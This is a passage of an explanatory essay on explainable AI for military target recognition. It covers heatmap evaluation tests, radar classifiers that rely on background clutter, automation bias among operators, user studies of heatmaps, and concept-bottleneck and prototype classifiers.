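| B | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
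| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both assign the field a contribution of 0.60 in all three cases, because both compare 0.80 with 0.20. If a passing cloud then lowers the brightness to 0.4, Program A's score stays the same, B's falls to 0.68, and C's rises to 0.90. An operator could not tell from the 0.60 whether the cloud would change the label.

The theorem concerns guarantees over many possible models, and the methods might work better on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested them on real networks, training ten on each of three standard image collections. Every method they tried performed close to random guessing, including LIME and the plain gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, they treated each pixel as a feature. Hardly anyone needs to know what one pixel does, and LIME might do better with patches the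 size of a turret.

They propose changing the feature and running the model again, as many times as necessary. In one of their examples, with ten features and a model whose score can't change too abruptly, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to catch more than 90 per cent of the cases in which the model is sensitive, without any false alarms. But an engineer who wants to know how clouds affect the labels can darken the field in a few hundred test pictures and see whether the labels change, without using a heatmap.

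### Deletion, insertion and disagreement

Changing the picture and running the program again can also test how good a heatmap is. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests along with RISE. In the deletion test, the software removes regions one by one, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how fast the program's score falls. In the insertion test, it starts with an empty picture, adds the regions in the same order, and records how fast the score rises. A better map should produce a faster fall in the deletion test and a faster rise in the insertion test.

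In the invented SA-22 picture, LIME ranked the three regions in the order radar, background, gun. Hiding them one after another in that order lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.35, then 0.15, then 0.05. If a display ranked the gun ahead of the background, the score would instead fall from 0.83 to 0.35, then 0.20, then 0.05. LIME's order does better on the deletion test because its score is 0.05 lower, but only after the second region is hidden.

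In these tests, the score may drop because a picture with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because of what the hole removed. The tests also favour LIME and RISE, which work by hiding regions. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that methods which fail the randomisation tests can do very well on other measures. A developer who reports one good score has therefore probably given little evidence that the highlighted regions show what the network used.

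Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommend using several measures together. They applied a range of explanation methods to six networks that recognise military vehicles, and the results varied with the network, the method and the measure. Some disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities and make different assumptions about what an "absent" region looks like. But an operator with two contradictory maps has no way to choose between them, and if the display shows only one map, she can't see the disagreement.

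Researchers have shown that slight changes to a picture, too small to affect the label, can also move the highlighted regions. Bauer and colleagues consider such a map unreliable because they think similar images should have similar explanations. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but a network could in principle reach the same label using different parts of the picture, in which case a faithful map should change.

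Bauer and colleagues add that a map can be valid even if it doesn't match what an expert expects. If it highlights the field instead of the vehicle, the fault may be in the network, as it was with the wolves in the snow.

### Radar pictures without the vehicle

Military researchers have studied this fault for two decades, mostly using MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers and the ZSU-234, a Soviet tracked anti-aircraft gun. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Each image shows a bright vehicle in the centre, a dark radar shadow behind it, and "clutter", the speckled echo of the surrounding grass. Networks now label about 99 per cent of the standard test images correctly.

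Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much of this success comes from the grass. They divided each picture into vehicle, shadow and background clutter, and ran the network on all eight combinations of visible and hidden regions. They filled the hidden regions with faint noise because a black patch would have looked like a radar shadow. They then calculated each region's Shapley value, which is how much revealing that region adds to the score, averaged over every order of revealing the three. In the invented SA-22 picture, the background's Shapley value is 0.235 out of a total of 0.78, or 30 per cent.

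Across eight real networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. The network with the highest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, so this usual measure of performance did not reveal a problem.

Li and colleagues traced part of the cause to brightness. In the training images the average ZSU-234 is about seven times as bright as its surroundings, while the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, is only about three times as bright. The test images have nearly the same ratios, so a network that learns them gets its reward. When Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the clutter at random during training, the reliance on it fell sharply in some networks and hardly at all in others:

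| Network | Clutter's share | Share with random brightness | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 7% | 95.7%, 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 27% | 11% | 97.2%, 90.5% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 98.0%, 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 45% | 98.2%, 95.2% |

They suspect that the larger networks also memorise the texture of the grass. The exact percentages deserve some caution. Shapley values belong to the family that the impossibility theorem covers, so a share of 36 per cent doesn't predict how a different field would change the score. The share also depends on the set-up. For the network MVGGNet, Li and colleagues found 34 per cent, whereas *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) gives 56 per cent, using two regions instead of three and a different selection of images.

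A cruder experiment avoids these difficulties. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of every MSTAR picture, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Another network, shown only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings, was correct 98.5 per cent of the time.

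So a network can score well with either source of information alone, but this doesn't show which it uses when it has both. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues come closer to an answer in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* by hiding regions from a network trained on whole pictures. According to Shaya, accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent without the clutter, almost as low as without the vehicle (27 per cent). Some of that drop may come from the blacked-out areas, which were not in the training pictures.

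The best evidence that networks use the background comes from testing them on new backgrounds. Shaya trained networks on only the simple scenes in ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. A network given whole pictures scored 96.8 per cent on those scenes and 22.8 per cent on new, more cluttered ones. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8 per cent on the new scenes. The background had therefore reduced the first network's accuracy, but removing it recovered only a small part of the loss. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored lower on the new scenes, with 16.8 per cent for whole pictures and 26.1 per cent for vehicles alone.

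### Who found the fault

Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005, more than a decade before Grad-CAM, that several recognition methods were exploiting clutter common to the training and test images. Heatmaps later gave conflicting answers. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and, Shaya reports, found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) used the same method on MSTAR, supported by LIME and SHAP, and concluded that the clutter "plays no role". The two networks may have differed in how much they relied on clutter, but anyone who read only the later paper would have been reassured about a data set in which the grass is enough to identify most of the vehicles.

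*PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include two researchers at the US Army Research Lab, proposes showing such maps to commanding officers. The system highlights the pixels that counted most and lists the most probable vehicle types. The paper says that correct labels rest mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while wrong ones often rest on the background, and it advises officers not to depend solely on the classifier when it is wrong. Since an officer doesn't know when it is wrong, he would have to treat a highlighted background as a warning. That would be useful if it were dependable, but *PAHD* illustrates it with three example images and reports no test of whether the maps show what the network used. Li and colleagues' results also count against it, because clutter contributed heavily to correct labels in their networks too.

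Engineers can make much better use of heatmaps than an operator can, because they can look for patterns across many images. Belloni and colleagues aligned all the pictures of one vehicle type so that they faced the same way, slid a small black square over them, and recorded at each position how many the network still labelled correctly. The resulting map, which covers the whole group of pictures, showed that the top of the vehicle and the sides facing the radar mattered most. An odd patch on a single map might be an accident of the method, but one that appears on hundreds of pictures of the same vehicle is worth testing. Engineers can test it because they know the true labels and can paste the vehicles onto other ground. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which swapping the background clutter in the test images reduced accuracy to between 50 and 60 per cent. The operator can't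 run such tests, because she has only one picture, doesn't know its true label, and can't see the same vehicle on different ground.

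## Do highlighted regions help people catch wrong classifications?

Mine hunters do work much like the drone operator's. They search sonar images of large areas of seabed and have to tell mines from harmless debris. This can be a heavy mental load, according to *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Mine-Hunter's Sonar Operators*, a talk listed by Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Recognition software now does the task nearly as well as human experts, but crews are reluctant to accept it.

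Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, had operators classify sonar images unaided, with the software's label, and with both the label and a heatmap. The heatmaps did not improve the classifications and lengthened response times, though half of the operators saw some use in them. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, a related paper on the tests, reports that the researchers measured the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions. Both probabilities are needed because an operator who called every object a mine would find every mine but also raise a false alarm for every rock.

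People often like heatmaps that don't help them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, of which only the mine-hunting study used sonar images. People often said that heatmaps increased their trust in the software, even when their decisions were no better. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55 per cent found a benefit, 30 per cent found harm and 70 per cent found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because a single study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure the size of the effects, but the review is still a reason not to take favourable reactions from the FCAS demonstrator's users as proof that its heatmap helps anyone reject a wrong label.

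### Agreeing more and catching more

An unchanged average, like the one in the mine-hunting tests, can hide two changes that cancel out. Operators might accept more of the software's correct labels and also more of its wrong ones. Researchers have to count the two separately to find out whether heatmaps help people catch errors. An operator who clicks "Confirm" every time accepts every correct label and catches none of the wrong ones. If the software is right nine times out of ten, she is also right nine times out of ten, which may be better than she could do alone.

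*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) is a literature review written for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It calls for testing the person and the machine together instead of either alone. This is sound advice, since even a perfectly faithful heatmap is useless if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. But a joint score doesn't show whether an operator checks the labels or always confirms them, unless the researchers also report how many wrong labels were accepted or rejected.

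Always confirming is an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or the lack of one, without adequate checking. This bias leads to errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong label, for example by confirming a timber lorry as an SA-22. It also leads to errors of omission, where she misses a real SA-22 because the software did not mark it.

The best-known military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews fired on two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and destroyed both. Automation bias contributed to these decisions, according to research cited by Hälterlein and Weber (*Ethik und Militär*, 2024), who also criticised the demonstrator's 2021 screen. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that in both cases the crew had the final say over firing but trusted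 incorrect signals from the automated radar. US Army researchers found an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators. The crews' authority to overrule the system did not prevent the shootdowns because they saw no reason to use it.

Hälterlein and Weber write that neither training nor explicit instructions to check can prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator does not solve the problem by itself. They suspect that a figure such as "83 per cent" makes the bias worse by seeming objective. A heatmap could in principle counteract the bias by giving the operator something specific to check. But it could also strengthen the bias, because a label with a reason looks more trustworthy than a label alone.

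### Factory workers and radiologists

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to pick out defective electronic products. Each worker had 35 minutes to check 200 images. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a score from the software, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

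In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Again, everyone saw the software's score, and some also saw a heatmap.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
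| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy rose in both experiments. It is the average of the percentage of cases with a defect or lesion that people got right and the percentage of cases without one that they got right.

The factory result strongly favors heatmaps. With heatmaps, workers accepted more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones. They took about five seconds per image either way. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the software alone.

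With heatmaps, the radiologists improved overall but overruled fewer of the software's wrong predictions. If the software classifies 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, then at the rates in the table, radiologists without heatmaps accept 58 of its correct predictions and overrule 12 of its wrong ones, so they get 70 X-rays right. With heatmaps they accept 66 and overrule 10, so they get 76 right. Their total goes up because they agree more often with software that is usually right. The drop in errors caught is small and may be partly due to chance, but the radiologists clearly did not show the improvement that the factory workers did.

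Whether six more correct answers justify two more undetected errors depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, and a single accuracy figure weights both kinds equally. If an operator wrongly rejects an SA-22, the missile system may shoot down the drone or an aircraft behind it, and if she wrongly confirms a lorry as an SA-22, the driver may die.

The experiments' results most likely differed because the highlighted spot was easier to check in the factory task than in the radiology task. A factory worker could compare it with the picture of a faultless product and see that a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a bright patch over a lung still had to decide whether the faint shadow underneath was a lesion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies how language models use automated tools to look for security flaws in code, summarises similar findings from earlier research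 on people. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

Whether a heatmap helps the drone operator depends on the object. If it shows her a row of missile tubes she had overlooked, she can quickly confirm the label. If it highlights a lump under a tarpaulin, she learns little, though she may feel more confident.

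### Unfamiliar objects and similar types

People who can't recognise an object themselves are in a poor position to overrule the software, and heatmaps seem to make them more likely to agree with it. In a study that Müller reviews, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to classify dog breeds. Heatmaps did not improve overall accuracy and made people more likely to agree with wrong labels. Heatmaps also reduced accuracy on the hardest pictures, which the researchers had altered to mislead the network.

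HIVE, a set of experiments that Kim and colleagues published in 2022, similarly found that heatmaps made people more likely to believe a label, even when it was wrong. One of its tasks resembles the whaling-ship display from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, which has a separate heatmap for each competing label. Participants saw a picture with four heatmaps under names such as "class 1", so they could tell the candidates apart only by the maps. They did better than random guessing, but according to Müller the maps did not help them tell the software's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. This weakens the case for copying that display, though the imaginary submarine officer also had the vessel's course and speed and his own knowledge of ships.

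Expertise does not reliably prevent the problem. Sayres and colleagues tested doctors checking retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. Heatmaps helped the doctors detect the disease when it was present, but also led them to diagnose it more often in healthy eyes. An operator looking for SA-22s could likewise mistake a harmless truck for one if the screen highlights a shape on its roof and she already expects to see a cannon.

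Better heatmaps may not help people catch wrong classifications. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps could lead people to agree with the software whether it was right or wrong. Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces and found that they did equally well with normal maps and deliberately distorted ones. Müller notes that automated measures of a heatmap's quality, including its faithfulness to the model, often fail to predict whether it will help people. Engineers could therefore fix the faithfulness problems that Adebayo and colleagues exposed and still have a display that doesn't help the operator.

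Heatmaps do help people notice when a network relies on something outside the object. In later experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a model for sale if it had learned to classify objects by their background. With other faults, such as pictures unlike the training data, they tended to ignore the heatmaps and go by the labels. When Colin and colleagues used a network that often confused two similar species of fox, heatmaps did not help people predict which species it would choose. Müller suggests this was because the maps looked almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

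Telling an SA-22 from a Tunguska is more like telling the foxes apart. In both cases the network uses the right part of the image, the turret or the muzzle, but gives the wrong label. Highlighting is more likely to expose the error when the software labels a timber lorry "SA-22" because of the field around it. But Li and colleagues found that correct labels can rest on the background too, so a highlighted background doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

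The operator wants to know what the object is, while an engineer wants to understand the network. Müller found that in tasks like the operator's, heatmaps helped only when the software was right.

### Knowing why the software makes mistakes

An alternative is to tell the operator why the software sometimes fails, in the hope that she will be more careful. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma judged, with the help of an automated aid, whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, showed a camouflaged soldier.

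The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who had heard the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

The explanation may have led students to excuse the aid's errors. A student who learns that the aid confuses shadows with soldiers sees each false alarm as an understandable slip instead of evidence that the aid is bad. This helps when the aid is good, because people who have seen a few errors may otherwise ignore useful advice, but when the aid is bad, it keeps them from treating the errors as a reason for distrust. The students relied on the aid more in both cases, so the explanation can't have taught them to tell a good aid from a bad one.

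An operator who knows that tarpaulins confuse the software has a similar problem. She might look more carefully at covered vehicles, as intended, but she might also conclude that the labels on uncovered ones are reliable, although nobody has told her so. The students were not soldiers and nothing depended on their answers, so the effect could well be larger or smaller in a military unit. The experiment is still a good reason to test a warning on operators before assuming that it makes them more cautious.

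### Vehicles that nobody marked

Explanations of labels can't directly prevent errors of omission, because an unmarked vehicle doesn't get one.

Research on alarms distinguishes "compliance", acting on a machine's signal, from "reliance", assuming all is well when there is no signal. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the two as somewhat independent and subject to different influences. A reliant operator turns to other tasks and expects an alert if there is a problem. She could therefore become very good at questioning the machine's labels and still never look at the trucks it left unmarked.

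*A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes participants who became more likely to miss problems that the automated system did not point out. They tended to trust the system over their own judgement even when their training suggested the plane might be at risk.

Highlighting may make omissions worse because it draws attention away from the rest of the image. Puri and colleagues gave experienced chess players three kinds of heatmap to help them choose a move. One kind helped, but the other two made the players perform worse because they highlighted too few squares or too many, and players could miss important features that weren't highlighted. Older experiments with displays that highlighted possible targets had a similar result. According to Müller, people performed better when the highlight was correct, but when it was wrong, they overlooked real targets and reported ones that did not exist.

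The benefit of a correct highlight in those experiments matters. Müller had to exclude several studies of target detection from her review because they compared people who had both the software and the heatmap with people who had neither. Her discouraging results therefore have little bearing on whether highlighting helps someone find a small vehicle in a large landscape. It very probably does when the software has found the vehicle. A plain box around the vehicle would do that job as well, and the demonstrator's screen shows one before the heatmap appears.

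### Half an hour or five minutes

Checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for having the software. Hälterlein and Weber present this as a dilemma, because operators who run all or most of the available checks on all or most of the objects largely lose the speed advantage, while operators who skip the checks have to trust the system.

If the software marks 60 objects and the operator spends thirty seconds on each, she needs half an hour. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in that time, so when she finishes, the first vehicle she checked may be far from where she saw it. At five seconds each, she finishes in five minutes, but she has time only for the enlarged picture and the percentage, and probably not for the heatmap, the intercepted signals and the rules of engagement.

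Checking the labels thoroughly takes half an hour instead of five minutes, but that may still be faster than working without the software. If the drone has filmed 600 vehicles, looking at each for 30 seconds would take five hours. Checking only the 60 that the software labelled would save nine tenths of that time. However, the operator saves this time by not looking at the other 540 vehicles, so she has to trust that the software was right not to label them.

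An obvious reply is that she can keep the long checks for doubtful cases. This works quite well on paper. Assume that 10 of the 60 labels are wrong, that a 30-second check catches 80 per cent of wrong labels, and that a 5-second check catches 30 per cent. Assume also that 40 labels have high confidence scores and 20 have low ones, and that the operator gives the long check only to the 20. The outcome depends on where the wrong labels are:

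| How the operator checks | Time | Wrong labels caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds for every label | 30 min | 8 of 10 |
| 5 seconds for every label | 5 min | 3 of 10 |
| Long checks for low scores; 8 wrong labels have low scores | 13 min 20 s | 7 of 10 |
| Long checks for low scores; 2 wrong labels have low scores | 13 min 20 s | 4 of 10 |
| Long checks for 20 labels picked at random | 13 min 20 s | 4.7 of 10 |

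If most of the wrong labels have low scores, the operator catches almost as many of them as with full checks, in less than half the time. The reply succeeds to that extent, and the choice is less stark than Hälterlein and Weber suggest.

If the software is confidently wrong, the plan does worse than picking labels to check at random. This could happen when an enemy parks decoys that look very like SA-22s, or when snow makes a common type of lorry resemble one. The operator would then spend her time on labels that are mostly correct and only glance at the wrong ones. She can safely sort her work by score only if the scores identify errors well in the conditions she is facing, and she can't learn from the screen whether they do.

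Heatmaps might also be a poor tool for doubtful cases. Müller reports that in an experiment by Cau and colleagues with images of degraded digits, people who saw heatmaps agreed more with the software's unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones than people without heatmaps did. The plan requires the opposite. An operator who opens the heatmap only for low scores could confirm labels she would otherwise have rejected. One experiment on digits is weak evidence about trucks, but it is easy enough to repeat with vehicles.

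Looking longer doesn't always help people catch errors. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) tested people on a program that reads handwritten digits, some in the familiar Western form and some in Kannada, a script from southern India. When the program misread a digit, people spent about 15 seconds on it in either script, but they struggled to recognise the errors in Kannada. An operator who doesn't know how a Tunguska differs from an SA-22 could also spend the full 30 seconds and learn nothing. The 80 per cent figure in the invented example is for an operator who knows the vehicles.

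Fuller explanations can make the time problem worse. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a display that shows several explanations of one label and the effect of removing parts of the image. People understood the network better with it than with plain heatmaps, but they needed 70 per cent more time. At that rate, 60 checks of 30 seconds each would take 51 minutes instead of 30. With an earlier version, people took 140 per cent more time than with no explanation and performed no better.

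The factory workers did not face this dilemma, since they caught nearly all of the wrong predictions while spending only five seconds per image. At that speed, an operator could check 60 labels in five minutes and still be a real safeguard. But the workers knew the product and had a faultless example beside every image. An operator viewing a half-covered truck from above may have no picture of a similarly covered SA-22 from that angle to compare it with.

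## Can a network's reasoning be put in terms an operator can follow?

In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, a paper on target recognition from the American arms maker Raytheon, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues argue that people who know the subject but not the software would rather have explanations built from concepts they already use than highlighted image regions. This is plausible, but they assume it without testing it. Engineers can produce such explanations by building the classifier around named parts or stored examples, by probing a finished classifier with altered inputs, or by having a language model write its reasons down.

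### A classifier that lists the parts first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the old idea of splitting a classifier in two. The first stage, a neural network $g$, takes the picture $x$ and estimates which concepts on a fixed list are present. The second stage, $f$, calculates the label, $f(g(x))$, from those estimates alone, which is why the list is called the bottleneck. Training requires pictures in which people have marked the concepts as well as the label.

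For the SA-22, the second stage could be a table of points. The points below are invented.

| Part | Found? | SA-22 | Tunguska | Timber lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar on a turret | yes | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Twin cannons | yes | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Wheels | yes | +2 | −3 | +3 |
| Tracks | no | (−3) | (+3) | (−3) |
| Total | | 6 | 1 | −3 |

The operator would see which parts the software had found and how many points each added, and she could check the parts against the enlarged picture. If the "wheels" turned out to be tracks half hidden by grass, she could correct the two entries, and the second stage would recalculate the scores as 1 point for the SA-22 and 7 for the Tunguska. This software certainly calculates the label from the parts it names, which is uncertain for the label on the demonstrator's 2021 screen.

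Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, replacing the model's values for only two concepts with the recorded ones reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-step scale of arthritis. These corrections came from the data set rather than from a doctor using the model. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the tests assume that experts never misidentify a part, but an operator looking down at a blurred turret will sometimes misidentify it.

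Somebody also has to mark the parts. This has been done for aircraft in the RarePlanes collection, which the Raytheon researchers used. It has 14,700 hand-annotated aircraft in satellite images, with details such as the number of engines and tail fins. A maker of an SA-22 classifier would need similar annotations for air-defence vehicles and for the lorries that resemble them.

### "Without the radar it would be a truck"

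Subtracting one column of points from another gives a contrastive explanation. The SA-22 beats the Tunguska by five points, all from the wheels, because the radar and the cannons count equally for both. It beats the timber lorry by nine points. The radar and the cannons each add five, and the wheels subtract one because they count more for the lorry.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different label. "Without the radar it would be labelled a truck" is false for this table, though it sounds plausible. With the radar entry set to "no", the SA-22 still leads the lorry by 4 points to 0. The lorry wins, by 3 to 2, only if the cannons are removed too. A display therefore has to calculate its counterfactuals. It also has to choose among several true ones, since swapping the wheels for tracks changes the label too. Sheh and Monteath warn that the answer to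 "how far would I need to move this attribute?" can become very complex when the boundary between labels is complicated.

The result also depends on what "without the radar" means. Koh and colleagues stress that they change an entry inside the model, not the object in the world, so setting "radar" to "no" tests only the second stage. Painting the radar out of the picture tests the whole chain, but the edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data. The operator probably wants to know about a real SA-22 whose crew has folded the radar down or covered it with a tarpaulin, and testing that requires filming one.

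Counterfactuals can also be made for a black box like the one in the demonstrator. Stramandinoli and colleagues describe StylEx, which trains an image generator to produce versions of a picture that differ in one attribute, and then shows how the classifier's answer changes. An operator could see the truck she is assessing with and without a turret. But StylEx finds the attributes automatically, and they may not mean anything to her. An older method, TCAV, avoids this problem by having engineers supply labelled examples of each concept and measuring how much each concept affects the classification, but it can't discover concepts that nobody thought of.

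For their prototype, the Raytheon researchers trained a second network, whose inside they could inspect, to count aircraft engines as the black box would, and applied Grad-CAM to it. Some of the maps highlighted wings, tails and engines, while others highlighted the edge of the picture. A version for tail fins did not seem to work at all. Even a perfect map would have explained only the second network, which could give the same labels as the black box for different reasons. As Sheh and Monteath point out, any set of decisions fits many explanations, but only one matches the process that produced them.

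### Comparison with stored examples

A prototype network gives the operator something to compare with her picture, as the factory workers had. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, presented ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind, which they developed with funding from the US Defense Department. It classifies a picture in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of seven by seven cells, each holding a long list of numbers.
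2. The software compares every cell with a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same length. There are ten per type, and each comes from a patch of a real training picture.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the best match anywhere in the grid.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each type.

The similarity score for a cell at distance $d$ from a prototype is

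$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The closer the match, the higher the score. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

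For the SA-22, the operator would see a box around the turret next to a training photograph of another turret, along with a score for the match. Further pairs would appear below. Suppose the matches with SA-22 prototypes add up to 7.5 and the matches with Tunguska prototypes to 5.2. Chen and colleagues begin training with a weight of 1 for a type's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other types. With those weights, the SA-22 gets 7.5 − 2.6 = 4.9 and the Tunguska gets 5.2 − 3.75 = 1.45. The operator could also look at the best Tunguska matches to judge for herself how close the alternative was.

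ProtoPNet needs only the type labels, so nobody has to mark parts. But its prototypes have no names, so when the screen pairs two turrets, the operator has to guess whether the match is based on the radar, the paint or the angle of the light.

### Rudin's case and the price in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's creators, made the general argument for such models in the 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper that criticised heatmaps. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same calculation, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly where the data consist of meaningful features. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable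 model performs equally well.

An operator would struggle to follow reasoning about pixels, since a single pixel means nothing to her. Experiments by Koh and colleagues give some idea of how much accuracy a network might lose by reasoning in concepts instead. Their networks had two stages, one that predicted concepts from the image and one that classified the image from those concepts. They trained the stages either jointly, so that the first could adjust its concepts to help the second, or independently.

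| Task (lower is better) | Standard network | Bottleneck, joint | Bottleneck, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in grading knees | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.435 |
| Bird species wrong | 17.5% | 19.9% | 24.0% |
| Bird species wrong, backgrounds swapped | 62.7% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

There was no loss of accuracy on the knee images. On the birds, the joint version made 2.4 more mistakes per 100 pictures and the independent version 6.5 more. Chen and colleagues report that a ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same network without prototypes, and that several combined can match some of the best networks, though an operator would then have several sets of comparisons to read.

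For the last row, Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The bottleneck models were more accurate, presumably because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds. This is perhaps the most promising result for target recognition, since radar classifiers rely heavily on the grass around a vehicle. But Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment, and the better models still got almost half of the birds wrong.

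Rudin's proposal is enough to choose between models only when they perform equally well. A bottleneck classifier for vehicles that made 2.4 more errors per 100 labels would still be the better choice if reading the parts let operators catch more than 2.4 additional errors per 100, assuming that all errors are equally bad. An experiment to test this would be easy to design, but Koh and colleagues did not run one, since all their corrections were simulated.

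### What the word "radar" can hide

The first stage of these models usually passes on a number, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. The argument for the models assumes that "radar: yes" tells the second stage only that the first stage found a radar. Suppose that joint training leads the first stage to output 0.95 for an SA-22's radar and 0.75 for a Tunguska's. The screen shows "radar: yes" for both, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the vehicles apart even when grass hides the wheels. The operator would not know why the label was right.

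Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training can therefore encode information about spread in the number for "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade will then change the recommendation by altering that information too.

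The same thing could happen to the operator. If she sees the Tunguska's radar clearly and raises 0.75 to 1, her correction is accurate but pushes the software towards "SA-22". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that human corrections can reduce the accuracy of a leaky model. When Koh and colleagues gave the true concept values to a model they had trained with little weight on the concepts, it did slightly worse on the knee X-rays.

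In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models for the knee task with only one concept each. A model given the true value of its concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. With joint training, models using a single number labelled with a clinical term predicted almost as well as those using all ten, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 compared with 0.42.

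Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the labels worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team. The paper tests for leakage by giving a simple classifier only the concepts that should be least informative about the label. The SA-22 and the Tunguska both have radar and cannons, so testers could give a classifier only the numbers for "radar" and "cannons" and see whether it can still tell the two vehicles apart. If it can, the numbers encode more than whether a vehicle has radar and cannons.

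Parisini and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to train the two stages independently and pass only a yes or a no from the first to the second. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. But independent training gave the more trustworthy list with a larger loss of accuracy, misclassifying 24 per cent of the birds.

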